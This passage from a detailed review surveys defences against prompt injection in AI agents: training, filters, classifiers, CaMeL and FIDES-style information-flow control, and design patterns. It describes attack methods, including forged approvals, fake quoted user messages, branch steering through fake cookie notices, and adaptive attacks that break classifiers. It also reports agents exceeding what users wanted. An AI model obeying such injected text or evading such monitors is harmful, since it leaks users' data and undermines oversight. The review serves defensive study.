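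A tool filter helps less when the task itself requires a powerful tool. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes an automated search for attacks on the coding agent Gemini CLI. A filter stopped many of the attacks and the agent still produced its code patches every time, but the search still completed five of the attacker's tasks. One likely reason is that a coding agent usually needs to run commands, and a command line can read files, fetch pages and send data by itself.

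A component that chooses tools for an agent can also become a target. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) describes a setup in which a small model picks tools for the agent from a catalogue of 42. The agent then received about 2.6 tools per task, and none of the three models tested became significantly less useful. But when an ordinary language model chose the tools, a poisoned tool description could fully control its choice.

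Connecting more tools can sometimes make an attack less effective. *SEAL* (2026) tuned a tool-poisoning attack on a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with three tools connected. The attack still worked moderately well with four or five tools but failed completely with twenty, apparently because the extra tools changed the model's input too much. When the tuning included larger sets of tools, the success rate with twenty tools rose from zero to 66.67%. A large set of tools may therefore stop an attacker who prepared for a different set, but it gives little protection against someone who can guess roughly which tools the agent has.

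Wang and colleagues repeated one explicit harmful request and changed only the installed skills. The agent complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, when it had no skills installed. In related tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 downloaded a suspicious program in all 39 trials and usually ran it, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The user made these requests openly, so they weren't injections. The results suggest that adding skills extends what an agent can do without necessarily making it more willing to do harm.

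## Can training and filters stop injected instructions?

Taking tools away from an agent limits what an attacker can gain but makes the agent less useful, so developers would rather keep the tools and stop the model from following injected instructions. They can mark untrusted text so that the model recognises it, train the model to ignore orders in such text, or run a second model that looks for attacks. These defences can greatly lower the attack success rate, but many published ones looked far stronger in their inventors' tests than when other researchers tried to break them.

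### Marking untrusted text

The easiest method changes only the model's input. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) describe three versions they tested at Microsoft. In each, the application alters the untrusted text before the model reads it. The developer explains the alteration in the system prompt and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text.

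The simplest version, delimiting, puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the mark appears throughout the document. Encoding converts the document into base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits. Capable models can decode this string, although people can't read it at a glance.

Without protection, roughly 50–60% of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in a summarising task. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well with it.

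These results came from 1,000 documents that all contained variations on one simple attack, an order to forget earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who learns which delimiters an application uses can just type them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that in Google's tests, the inserted symbols worked mainly by breaking familiar attack phrases into unfamiliar tokens. If so, the model isn't really learning where the text came from, and the symbols may do little to stop an attacker who avoids those phrases.

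### Training the model to rank its sources

A developer who controls the model can train it to prioritize instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's version, in which the developer's system message has the highest privilege, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and finally the results of tools.

The model should still follow lower-level instructions that fit the higher-level ones. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should comply because the request fits the developer's purpose. If the user tells it that it is now a gardening assistant, it should keep selling cars. Wallace and colleagues call these aligned and misaligned instructions, and generated different training examples for each.

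For aligned instructions, "The Instruction Hierarchy" splits a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and places them at different levels. It then trains the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, it trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. To cover indirect injection, it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, to train a second model to plant instructions in web search results. The first model then learns to ignore them and give its original answer.

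After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo became more robust in every evaluation, including against jailbreaks, which the researchers had left out of the training data. The model also sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a later training set, built at OpenAI, that raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. The training generated new attacks as the model improved.

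For simplicity, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. That suits a search assistant, but it's awkward for an agent whose user asks it to carry out the steps in a colleague's email. The hierarchy also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes the model give more weight to any text an application puts under a privileged tag. If the application mislabels an attacker's text as privileged, the training therefore helps the attacker.

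### Training the model to prefer the right answer

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, train the model on pairs of answers instead. Each example has an input $x$ that contains an injection, a good answer $y_w$ that follows the real instruction, and a bad answer $y_l$ that follows the injection. An earlier method, StruQ, used only the good answers and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x).$$

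Training a model only on answers that ignore the injection ($y_w$) makes those answers more likely, but it doesn't necessarily make answers that obey the injection ($y_l$) less likely. A language model has so many possible answers that both can become more likely at the expense of the rest. SecAlign instead uses preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour $y_w$ over $y_l$. Nobody has to label the pairs by hand, because whoever plants the injection in the training data already knows which answer obeys it.

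SecAlign also marks the boundary between instructions and data with special delimiters. As *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains, a filter removes any copies of those delimiters from the untrusted text, so an attacker can't fake the boundary by typing them.

Chen and colleagues trained their models on two simple types of attack. Handwritten attacks then succeeded 0% of the time, and attacks optimised by an algorithm succeeded less than 10% of the time in most cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the defence would generalise to attacks nobody had invented yet.

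### Scanning text and blocking actions

A classifier is a separate model that sorts its input into categories, such as safe and unsafe. Developers can use one to scan incoming text and another to judge the agent's proposed actions. Auto mode, an optional setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, does both. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it works like this:

1. When a tool returns a result, a classifier called a probe scans it. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning but leaves the text in place.
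2. The agent reads the result and proposes its next tool call. Low-risk calls, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without further checks.
3. For other calls, including shell commands and web requests, a second classifier gives a quick yes or no. Anthropic tuned this stage to block too much rather than too little.
4. If the quick check flags the call, the same classifier looks again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
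5. The agent receives the reason for any block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

The second classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Hostile text in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and a hijacked agent can't use explanations to justify a harmful call. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address. The classifier never receives the file, but it can detect that the agent is about to send passwords and that the user didn't ask for this.

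In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second look reduced that to 0.4%, but it also meant that more dangerous actions were missed. The full action classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

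Neither miss rate measures how often prompt injection succeeds. The 52 cases involved an overeager agent and no attacker, and an injection would first have to get past the probe and the agent. However, nobody had designed those actions to fool the classifier, as an attacker might. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

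That weakness matters for attacks that stay close to the user's request. For example, Choi and colleagues used forged records to get coding agents to merge harmful code. The user had asked for a merge if the code was safe, so the action looks authorised.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Developers had often tested their defences on fixed collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods chosen and tuned for each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and USENIX Security accepted the paper for its 2026 conference.

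The researchers' automated attacks all ran in a loop that proposed candidate texts, scored how well each worked, and used the best to produce the next batch. One version used the model's internal gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. Another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model modify the most promising candidates. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

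| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains on good answers | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on pairs of answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
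| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The remaining two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and the attacks succeeded against them at least 96% of the time. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, as few as 1% had succeeded against Spotlighting and 2% against Meta SecAlign, a larger successor to the original SecAlign.

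A defence can do well on a fixed test by learning the stock phrases in it, and several of these defences were designed or trained using known attacks. Many of the new attacks contained no such phrases. Some presented the harmful action as company policy, or as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. When earlier researchers did use automated search, they usually ran a general-purpose method without adapting it to the defence.

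The MELON defence relies on an injection causing the same tool calls whatever the user has asked for, so it runs the agent again with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. An attacker who knows this can adapt by writing instructions that take effect only when the agent isn't summarising.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, against classifiers, access to the confidence score. They tested whether each defence could be broken and left the question of how much effort that would take for later work. The 96% success rate against Meta SecAlign therefore doesn't mean that 96% of hostile emails would work. The figures also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers didn't test them all on the same benchmarks. They still recommend classifiers as a limited extra layer that can block unsophisticated attacks.

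They also argue that training is more likely to work if the attacks keep changing while the model learns. *SecPO* (2026) uses this approach. At each step, an attacking model rewrites the injections, a judge picks the versions that work best on the partly trained model, and the model then learns from those. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. In December 2025, OpenAI described a similar cycle for its Atlas browser, in which it trains new versions of the agent on the automated attacks that succeed against the current one.

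### Does a larger collection of attacks help?

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the automated attacker that finds the most attacks is also the best source of attacks to train on, using two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the training tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

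The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 tasks with three attacks that neither had seen. They recorded the worst of the three results. Attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with supervised training, in which the model imitates recorded good behaviour instead of learning from rewards.

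| Model and training | Hijacked after RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Only the first row shows a large difference. For Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks), so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of size. The results support the claim that more attacks don't guarantee a safer model, but they don't show that a larger collection is usually worse.

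He and colleagues think the problem is a lack of variety. An attacker that earns a reward for every success can find one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and then reword it thousands of times. Their remedy is to reward new tricks. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and an algorithm condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of 32 basic strategies. Another model then scores how fully the dictionary explains each new attack, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If $E$ is that score and $s$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, the attacker earns an extra reward of

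$$r = s(1 - E).$$

The attacker gets almost no reward for rewording a familiar trick or for trying a new one that fails. The software rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a new trick stops bringing a reward once the attacker has used it for a while.

PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it and whether its next tool call serves the user's goal. During training, the software compares how likely each token of the agent's response would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the agent had been told to obey it. This gives the agent more precise feedback than a single pass or fail at the end of a task. The difference matters because ordinary training can make an agent safer by making it less capable. After supervised training on the older collections, Llama's success on ordinary tasks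 fell from 40% to about 16%.

With PIPETTE, two search-based attacks succeeded on 0–10% of the 40 tasks across three models. PIPETTE reduced the stronger attack's success rate from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Both models did almost as well as before on ordinary tasks.

With 40 tasks, one extra success moves the rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a measured 10% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 23%. The tasks were harder than average because the researchers picked ones where fixed attacks had already beaten an unprotected model. But the attackers were fairly weak. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, with about 250 attempts per task and no instructions about PIPETTE. Nasr et al. would want PIPETTE tested against attackers who had studied it. He et al. also accept that lack of variety may not be the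 only reason the larger collection did worse.

### The defense trilemma

Some researchers have tried to prove that certain defences can't work, however well developers build them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, meaning software that rewrites a prompt before the model reads it. They give every prompt $x$ a danger score $f(x)$ and call it safe if the score is below a threshold $\tau$. The wrapper turns $x$ into $D(x)$. They prove that no wrapper can have all of these properties:

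- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, leaving every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, so $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt.

The proof assumes that the danger score is also continuous, that safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it has no gaps. Some sequence of safe prompts must then converge to a prompt $z$ exactly on the threshold. The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and is continuous, so it must leave $z$ unchanged too. Therefore $f(D(z)) = f(z) = \tau$, and the wrapper does not make $z$ safe.

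This failure is small because $z$ is only borderline, but Bhatt and colleagues show that a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold if danger rises steeply enough near $z$. The theorem is correct, as a computer proof checker has confirmed, but its assumptions exclude many real defences. For example, a classifier that blocks some texts and allows others isn't continuous, and a developer who accepts changes to a few harmless prompts gives up strict utility preservation. The researchers list training, new model architectures, output checks and human review as methods their proof doesn't rule out.

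Real text is also discrete, because it consists of separate words and characters. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a complete wrapper must give at least two different prompts the same rewrite. This seems acceptable, because a filter that replaces every attack with a blank message does the same.

### When the text alone can't settle it

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that a prompt's text often doesn't determine whether a request is acceptable, although scoring each prompt for danger assumes that it does. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The agent should help if that is true, but the same email is an attack if it is false.

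They base their argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions people may pass it on. An attacker can make a forbidden flow look legitimate by faking any of these, for example by forging an approval.

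The formal version compares two situations that look identical to the agent even after it has checked everything it can. In one, the action is appropriate, and in the other, an attacker has faked the context. The agent must therefore act with the same probability $p$ in both, so it carries out the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the legitimate request with probability $1-p$. Reducing one error increases the other by the same amount.

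Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that an attacker can always create such a pair. Better verification can separate the two situations, for instance if the department head signs approvals cryptographically or the agent asks the user. They claim that a fully autonomous agent will keep facing cases it can't verify, because attackers can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some of them.

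Their experiments make this seem realistic. They had one model repeatedly rewrite emails until an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply, although the user had authorised only reading. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. Any sent email counted as a success, so many of these failures would be less serious than data theft.

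Two injection classifiers also performed close to chance at separating emails that falsely claimed authority from neutral ones. Training against injections seemed to make models less safe in this setting. Meta SecAlign sent a reply without authorisation for 88.2% of the emails claiming authority, compared with 54.0% for the Llama model it was built on. It had learned to resist text that looks like an injection, which is a different skill from working out what the user has allowed.

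### Never fully solved, but much improved

OpenAI predicted in December 2025 that prompt injection would probably never be fully "solved", and later results have not disproved this. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside tester hired by Anthropic, made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. Willison reports that none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and would "love to believe" that Anthropic had solved the problem. But according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a researcher published an attack a month later that was outside the test set and worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of every five runs.

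The prediction and the improvement are compatible because solving prompt injection in OpenAI's sense would require confidence about attacks that nobody has written yet, and tests can measure only existing ones. OpenAI said in the same post that firm guarantees were difficult, and that it aimed to reduce real-world risk and make attacks harder to carry out. Training and filters can do both without stopping every attack. If a working attack takes an expert weeks to find, mass emails to strangers may no longer be worth the effort, though a company with valuable secrets could still be. The protection also weakens once someone publishes or sells a working attack, because others can reuse it with little effort until the developer fixes the weakness.

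## Can system design contain an agent that has been fooled?

Training and filters make a model less likely to obey hostile text. The NCSC advised assuming that the model will sometimes obey it anyway, and using ordinary software to limit the harm. This software can block a forbidden tool call every time, even though it can't identify which sentences are attacks.

The simplest rule takes tools away from an agent once it reads anything an outsider could have written. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a computer proof checker to analyze this rule, comparing the agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn no more about the user's data from it than from the twin. An assistant can therefore pass even if it tells anyone requesting a meeting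 when its user is free, because the twin does that too.

Dongol proves that an agent passes this test if, when it first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The result holds whichever instructions the model obeys, as long as each injection causes a single call and the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on the secrets. If the software withdraws the tools any later, an injection can use them first. The proof covers only leaks, not attacks that make a payment or delete a file. The rule also excludes tasks such as answering email.

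### Two models instead of one

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way for the agent to keep its tools. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1 and passes only that name back. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and shows it to the user when the privileged model issues a command to display VAR2. A hostile email can corrupt the summary, but the privileged model, which controls the mailbox, never reads the email.

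Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and any mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker who hijacks a summary could also use it to persuade the user to copy private data into the attacker's website.

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified another weakness in Willison's pattern in their 2025 paper on a system called CaMeL. The quarantined model often supplies values for the privileged model's tool calls, such as an email address, and an attacker can change those values. CaMeL therefore tracks the values as well as separating the models. Willison (2025) explains the mechanism with a similar example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

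A user asks the agent to send the report to the address in Bob's notes. The planner, which is CaMeL's privileged model, sees the request but not the notes, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python:

```
notes = read_file("Bob's notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes, type=email)
report = read_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
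```

An interpreter, again ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It tags each value with its source and who may read it. The address comes from the notes, so it inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and either allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Now suppose that an attacker can edit the notes.

| What the attacker writes | What happens |
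|---|---|
| An order to forward the whole mailbox | Nothing, because the program contains no such call |
| An order to attach the payroll file too | Nothing, because the program attaches only the report |
| An order to return a paragraph instead of an address | The interpreter rejects the value, because it isn't an email address |
| The attacker's own address, presented as Bob's | The program sends the report to the attacker unless a policy forbids it |

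The last attack is a simple case of agent data injection. The program runs exactly as the planner wrote it, so separating the models doesn't help.

A policy could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, such as the user's address book. That would stop the attacker, but it would also block the legitimate email if Bob's address appears only in the notes. A policy could instead check who is allowed to read the report. If the report is tagged with Bob's real address as a permitted recipient, the interpreter can allow that address and refuse the attacker's. But someone has to attach that tag correctly before the attack.

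### What CaMeL costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the policy checks off, it completed 32 of 48 runs (67%) using GPT-5.2 and 34 (71%) using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 (37.5%) with each model. The margins of error are more than 20 percentage points because there are so few tasks, but the drop was large with both models.

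The researchers also attacked CaMeL. Attacks succeeded in five of the 622 completed runs with the policy checks off and in none of the 588 with them on. Separating the models provided nearly all the protection in this test, while the policies stopped the last few attacks but prevented almost half of the otherwise completed tasks from being completed. The test probably understates the value of policies, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that the user's task would never involve. An attacker who knew that the target used CaMeL would choose an attack that fits the program, such as supplying a false address.

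*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, reports running CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. This required adapting CaMeL's code, which may have caused it to fail some tasks. CaMeL's results are sensitive to such details because its planner has to write code to handle tool results it has never seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report that they had to add descriptions of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

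Peters-Gill and colleagues also compared CaMeL with undefended agents on newer models, using 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Giving every agent its own CaMeL protection lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners therefore seem to reduce the loss. However, the researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so these figures don't include the effect of policies on task completion.

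CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task, using GPT-4o.

### Information-flow labels

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older security method that labels data and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's version for agents. FIDES keeps the usual agent loop instead of planning the whole task in advance.

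A label can record the set of people $W(x)$ who could have written a piece of data $x$ and the set $R(x)$ who may read it. When the agent combines $x$ and $y$, the result gets the label

$$W(xy) = W(x) \cup W(y), \qquad R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Anyone who could have written to either file could also have tampered with the summary.

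FIDES checks two kinds of policy before a tool call. The first allows a consequential action only if untrusted data has not influenced it. The second allows the agent to send data $x$ only to people in $R(x)$, the set of people allowed to see it. The second kind doesn't prevent a hijack, but it stops a hijacked agent from sending a secret to anyone else.

In an ordinary agent loop, these rules quickly become too strict. One untrusted email makes the whole context window untrusted, and the software has to block every later action that requires trust. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in named variables, much as Willison proposed. The model can query a quarantined model about the data and restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy can then permit actions based on that answer, because a single "yes" is too short to contain an instruction, though an attacker may still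 be able to change it to "no".

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the shares of tasks completed with no attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without policies and never against FIDES with policies, after the researchers excluded three cases that AgentDojo wrongly counted as successes. A better model recovered some of the lost tasks. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with the weaker model.

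The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, and no company has a list of the fields that future attackers will use. *A2M* (2026), a paper on hijacking agents through MCP, reports a less favourable result for a defence modelled on FIDES. With the model GLM-4.6, three types of attack still succeeded 11.1% to 22.9% of the time. The defence was not Microsoft's own system, so the result doesn't contradict Costa and colleagues, but it suggests that a company can adopt the idea and still be vulnerable to some attacks.

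### Six design patterns

CaMeL and FIDES are elaborate systems, and many applications could use something simpler. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by Beurer-Kellner and ten colleagues from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. They deliberately give up on agents that can do any task, and describe six patterns that each rule something out:

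| Pattern | What it forbids | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Returning the results of actions to the model, which only picks from a fixed list | Reacting to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | Letting tool results add or change tool calls | Changing its plan partway through |
| Map-reduce | Letting one model read all the documents; isolated models each read one and return a restricted answer | Detailed comparison between documents |
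| Dual model | Showing untrusted text to the model that has tools | Choosing its next step from that text |
| Code then execute | Calls outside a program written in advance | Improvising when something unexpected happens |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's prompt in view once the software has turned it into a query | Tailoring the answer to the user's exact words |

Context minimisation is for cases where the user may be the attacker, as with a shop's public chatbot. The other five patterns mainly limit the effect of text the agent retrieves. A company can also use different patterns for different jobs, because an assistant that sorts job applications doesn't need the same freedom as one that books travel.

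### Agents that have to look before they act

Planning in advance works well if the right steps don't depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues found that the steps depended on what the agent read in only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, but in about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. Browser and coding agents constantly have to choose their next step based on what they read. A browser agent can't know whether a page will open with a cookie notice, and a coding agent has to see an error before it can fix it.

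*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. The planner writes one long program with a branch for every situation it can predict. The average program had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. As the program runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers narrow questions, such as where a button is.

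The paper reports that this design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, assuming that it gets five attempts at each task and that someone can pick out the one that worked. On its first attempt, the protected agent completed 28% of the 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The researchers also adapted FIDES, which completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL. FIDES used so many tokens because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

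Attackers could also exploit the branches. Most of the programs included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers made an advertisement that looked like one. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker gives no instructions and only influences which planned steps the agent takes. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion, but attacks got past both checks.

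*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) proposes COBRA, a system that fixes the permitted websites, tools and values for every branch before the agent sees any untrusted content. Software between the agent and the network then checks each request. This is more informative than checking a click, because the same click could open a tab or confirm a bank transfer.

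On the researchers' own benchmark, attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a dual-model agent without these limits and never against COBRA. The zero is partly built into the test, which counts an attack as successful only if it violates the limits in force at that point. The results on other researchers' benchmarks are more informative:

- COBRA can check individual operations on a website only if it has an approved description of them. Without descriptions, all 14 attacks that misused a site the user had asked for succeeded. With descriptions, none did.
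- Of 1,223 tool-poisoning attacks, COBRA blocked the 1,210 that changed the agent's tool call. In the other 13, the call was identical to a legitimate one and only the server's hidden behaviour differed, as with postmark-mcp.

COBRA also completed fewer tasks than an ordinary agent using the same model. With Claude Sonnet 5 and up to five attempts, it completed 140 of 361 computer tasks (39%), compared with 184 (51%) for the ordinary agent. Most websites don't publish a description that COBRA could use, so the researchers built a crawler to write them. Its descriptions included every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks.

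A fixed program is an even worse fit for debugging, where each test result may change the next edit. *APEX* describes a defence that may suit coding agents better. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the software turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects and where each argument may come from. The contract doesn't prescribe the steps, so the agent can explore, and the software checks only the calls that would affect the outside world. The software also plants decoy values in untrusted content. If a decoy appears in a proposed call, the agent must have used information that the contract doesn't allow. The attack success rate was 0% on five benchmarks and 0.56% on a sixth. These results depend on the contract correctly capturing what the user wanted, and a model has to write it.

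### Gaps between protected parts

A system can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with one agent that read a database, one that sent messages, and one that coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had put an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

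The database agent and the coordinator handled the text correctly, because neither planner saw it. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner read the hostile instruction as part of a trusted request and wrote a program that sent the extra email.

The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains text from a tool. In a test with 949 attacks per model, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Every attack that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent had crossed from one agent to another in this way.

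The tracking itself can be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's tags only in code that runs. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "rich" and clears it only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the clearing step doesn't run, so the flag keeps its public tag even though it now reveals that the balance isn't low. An attacker can't easily exploit this, because the planner writes the program without reading the attacker's text. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, on an interpreter whose tracking they had proved correct with a proof checker.

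FIDES tracks data that the agent copies into a call, but by design it does not track a related kind of leak, which is what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking such inferences would rule out too many useful tasks. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, adds that data transfers that each satisfy CaMeL's policies can still leak information in combination.

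### Which guarantees depend on labels and policies

Even without labels, CaMeL can stop an attacker from adding a new action, as long as the planner receives only trusted text and the interpreter follows the program. This guarantee fails if the user pastes hostile text into the request, a gap that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also identifies.

Protecting the details of a planned action, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment, depends on policies and on labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted. If a company labels Bob's notes as trusted because only employees can edit them, an attacker who gets into one employee's account can change the recipient's address in the notes without violating any policy. If the company labels too much as untrusted, the agent can't do its work or keeps asking for approval. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain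 the policies, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble doing that himself.

Some tasks require the agent to trust a document that an attacker may have written. Randori's planner can handle them by declaring in advance that a specific untrusted value is acceptable for a specific use. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was on the same task, and CaMeL's developers had placed that attack outside the threats the system was meant to stop.

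## What can permissions and user approval prevent?

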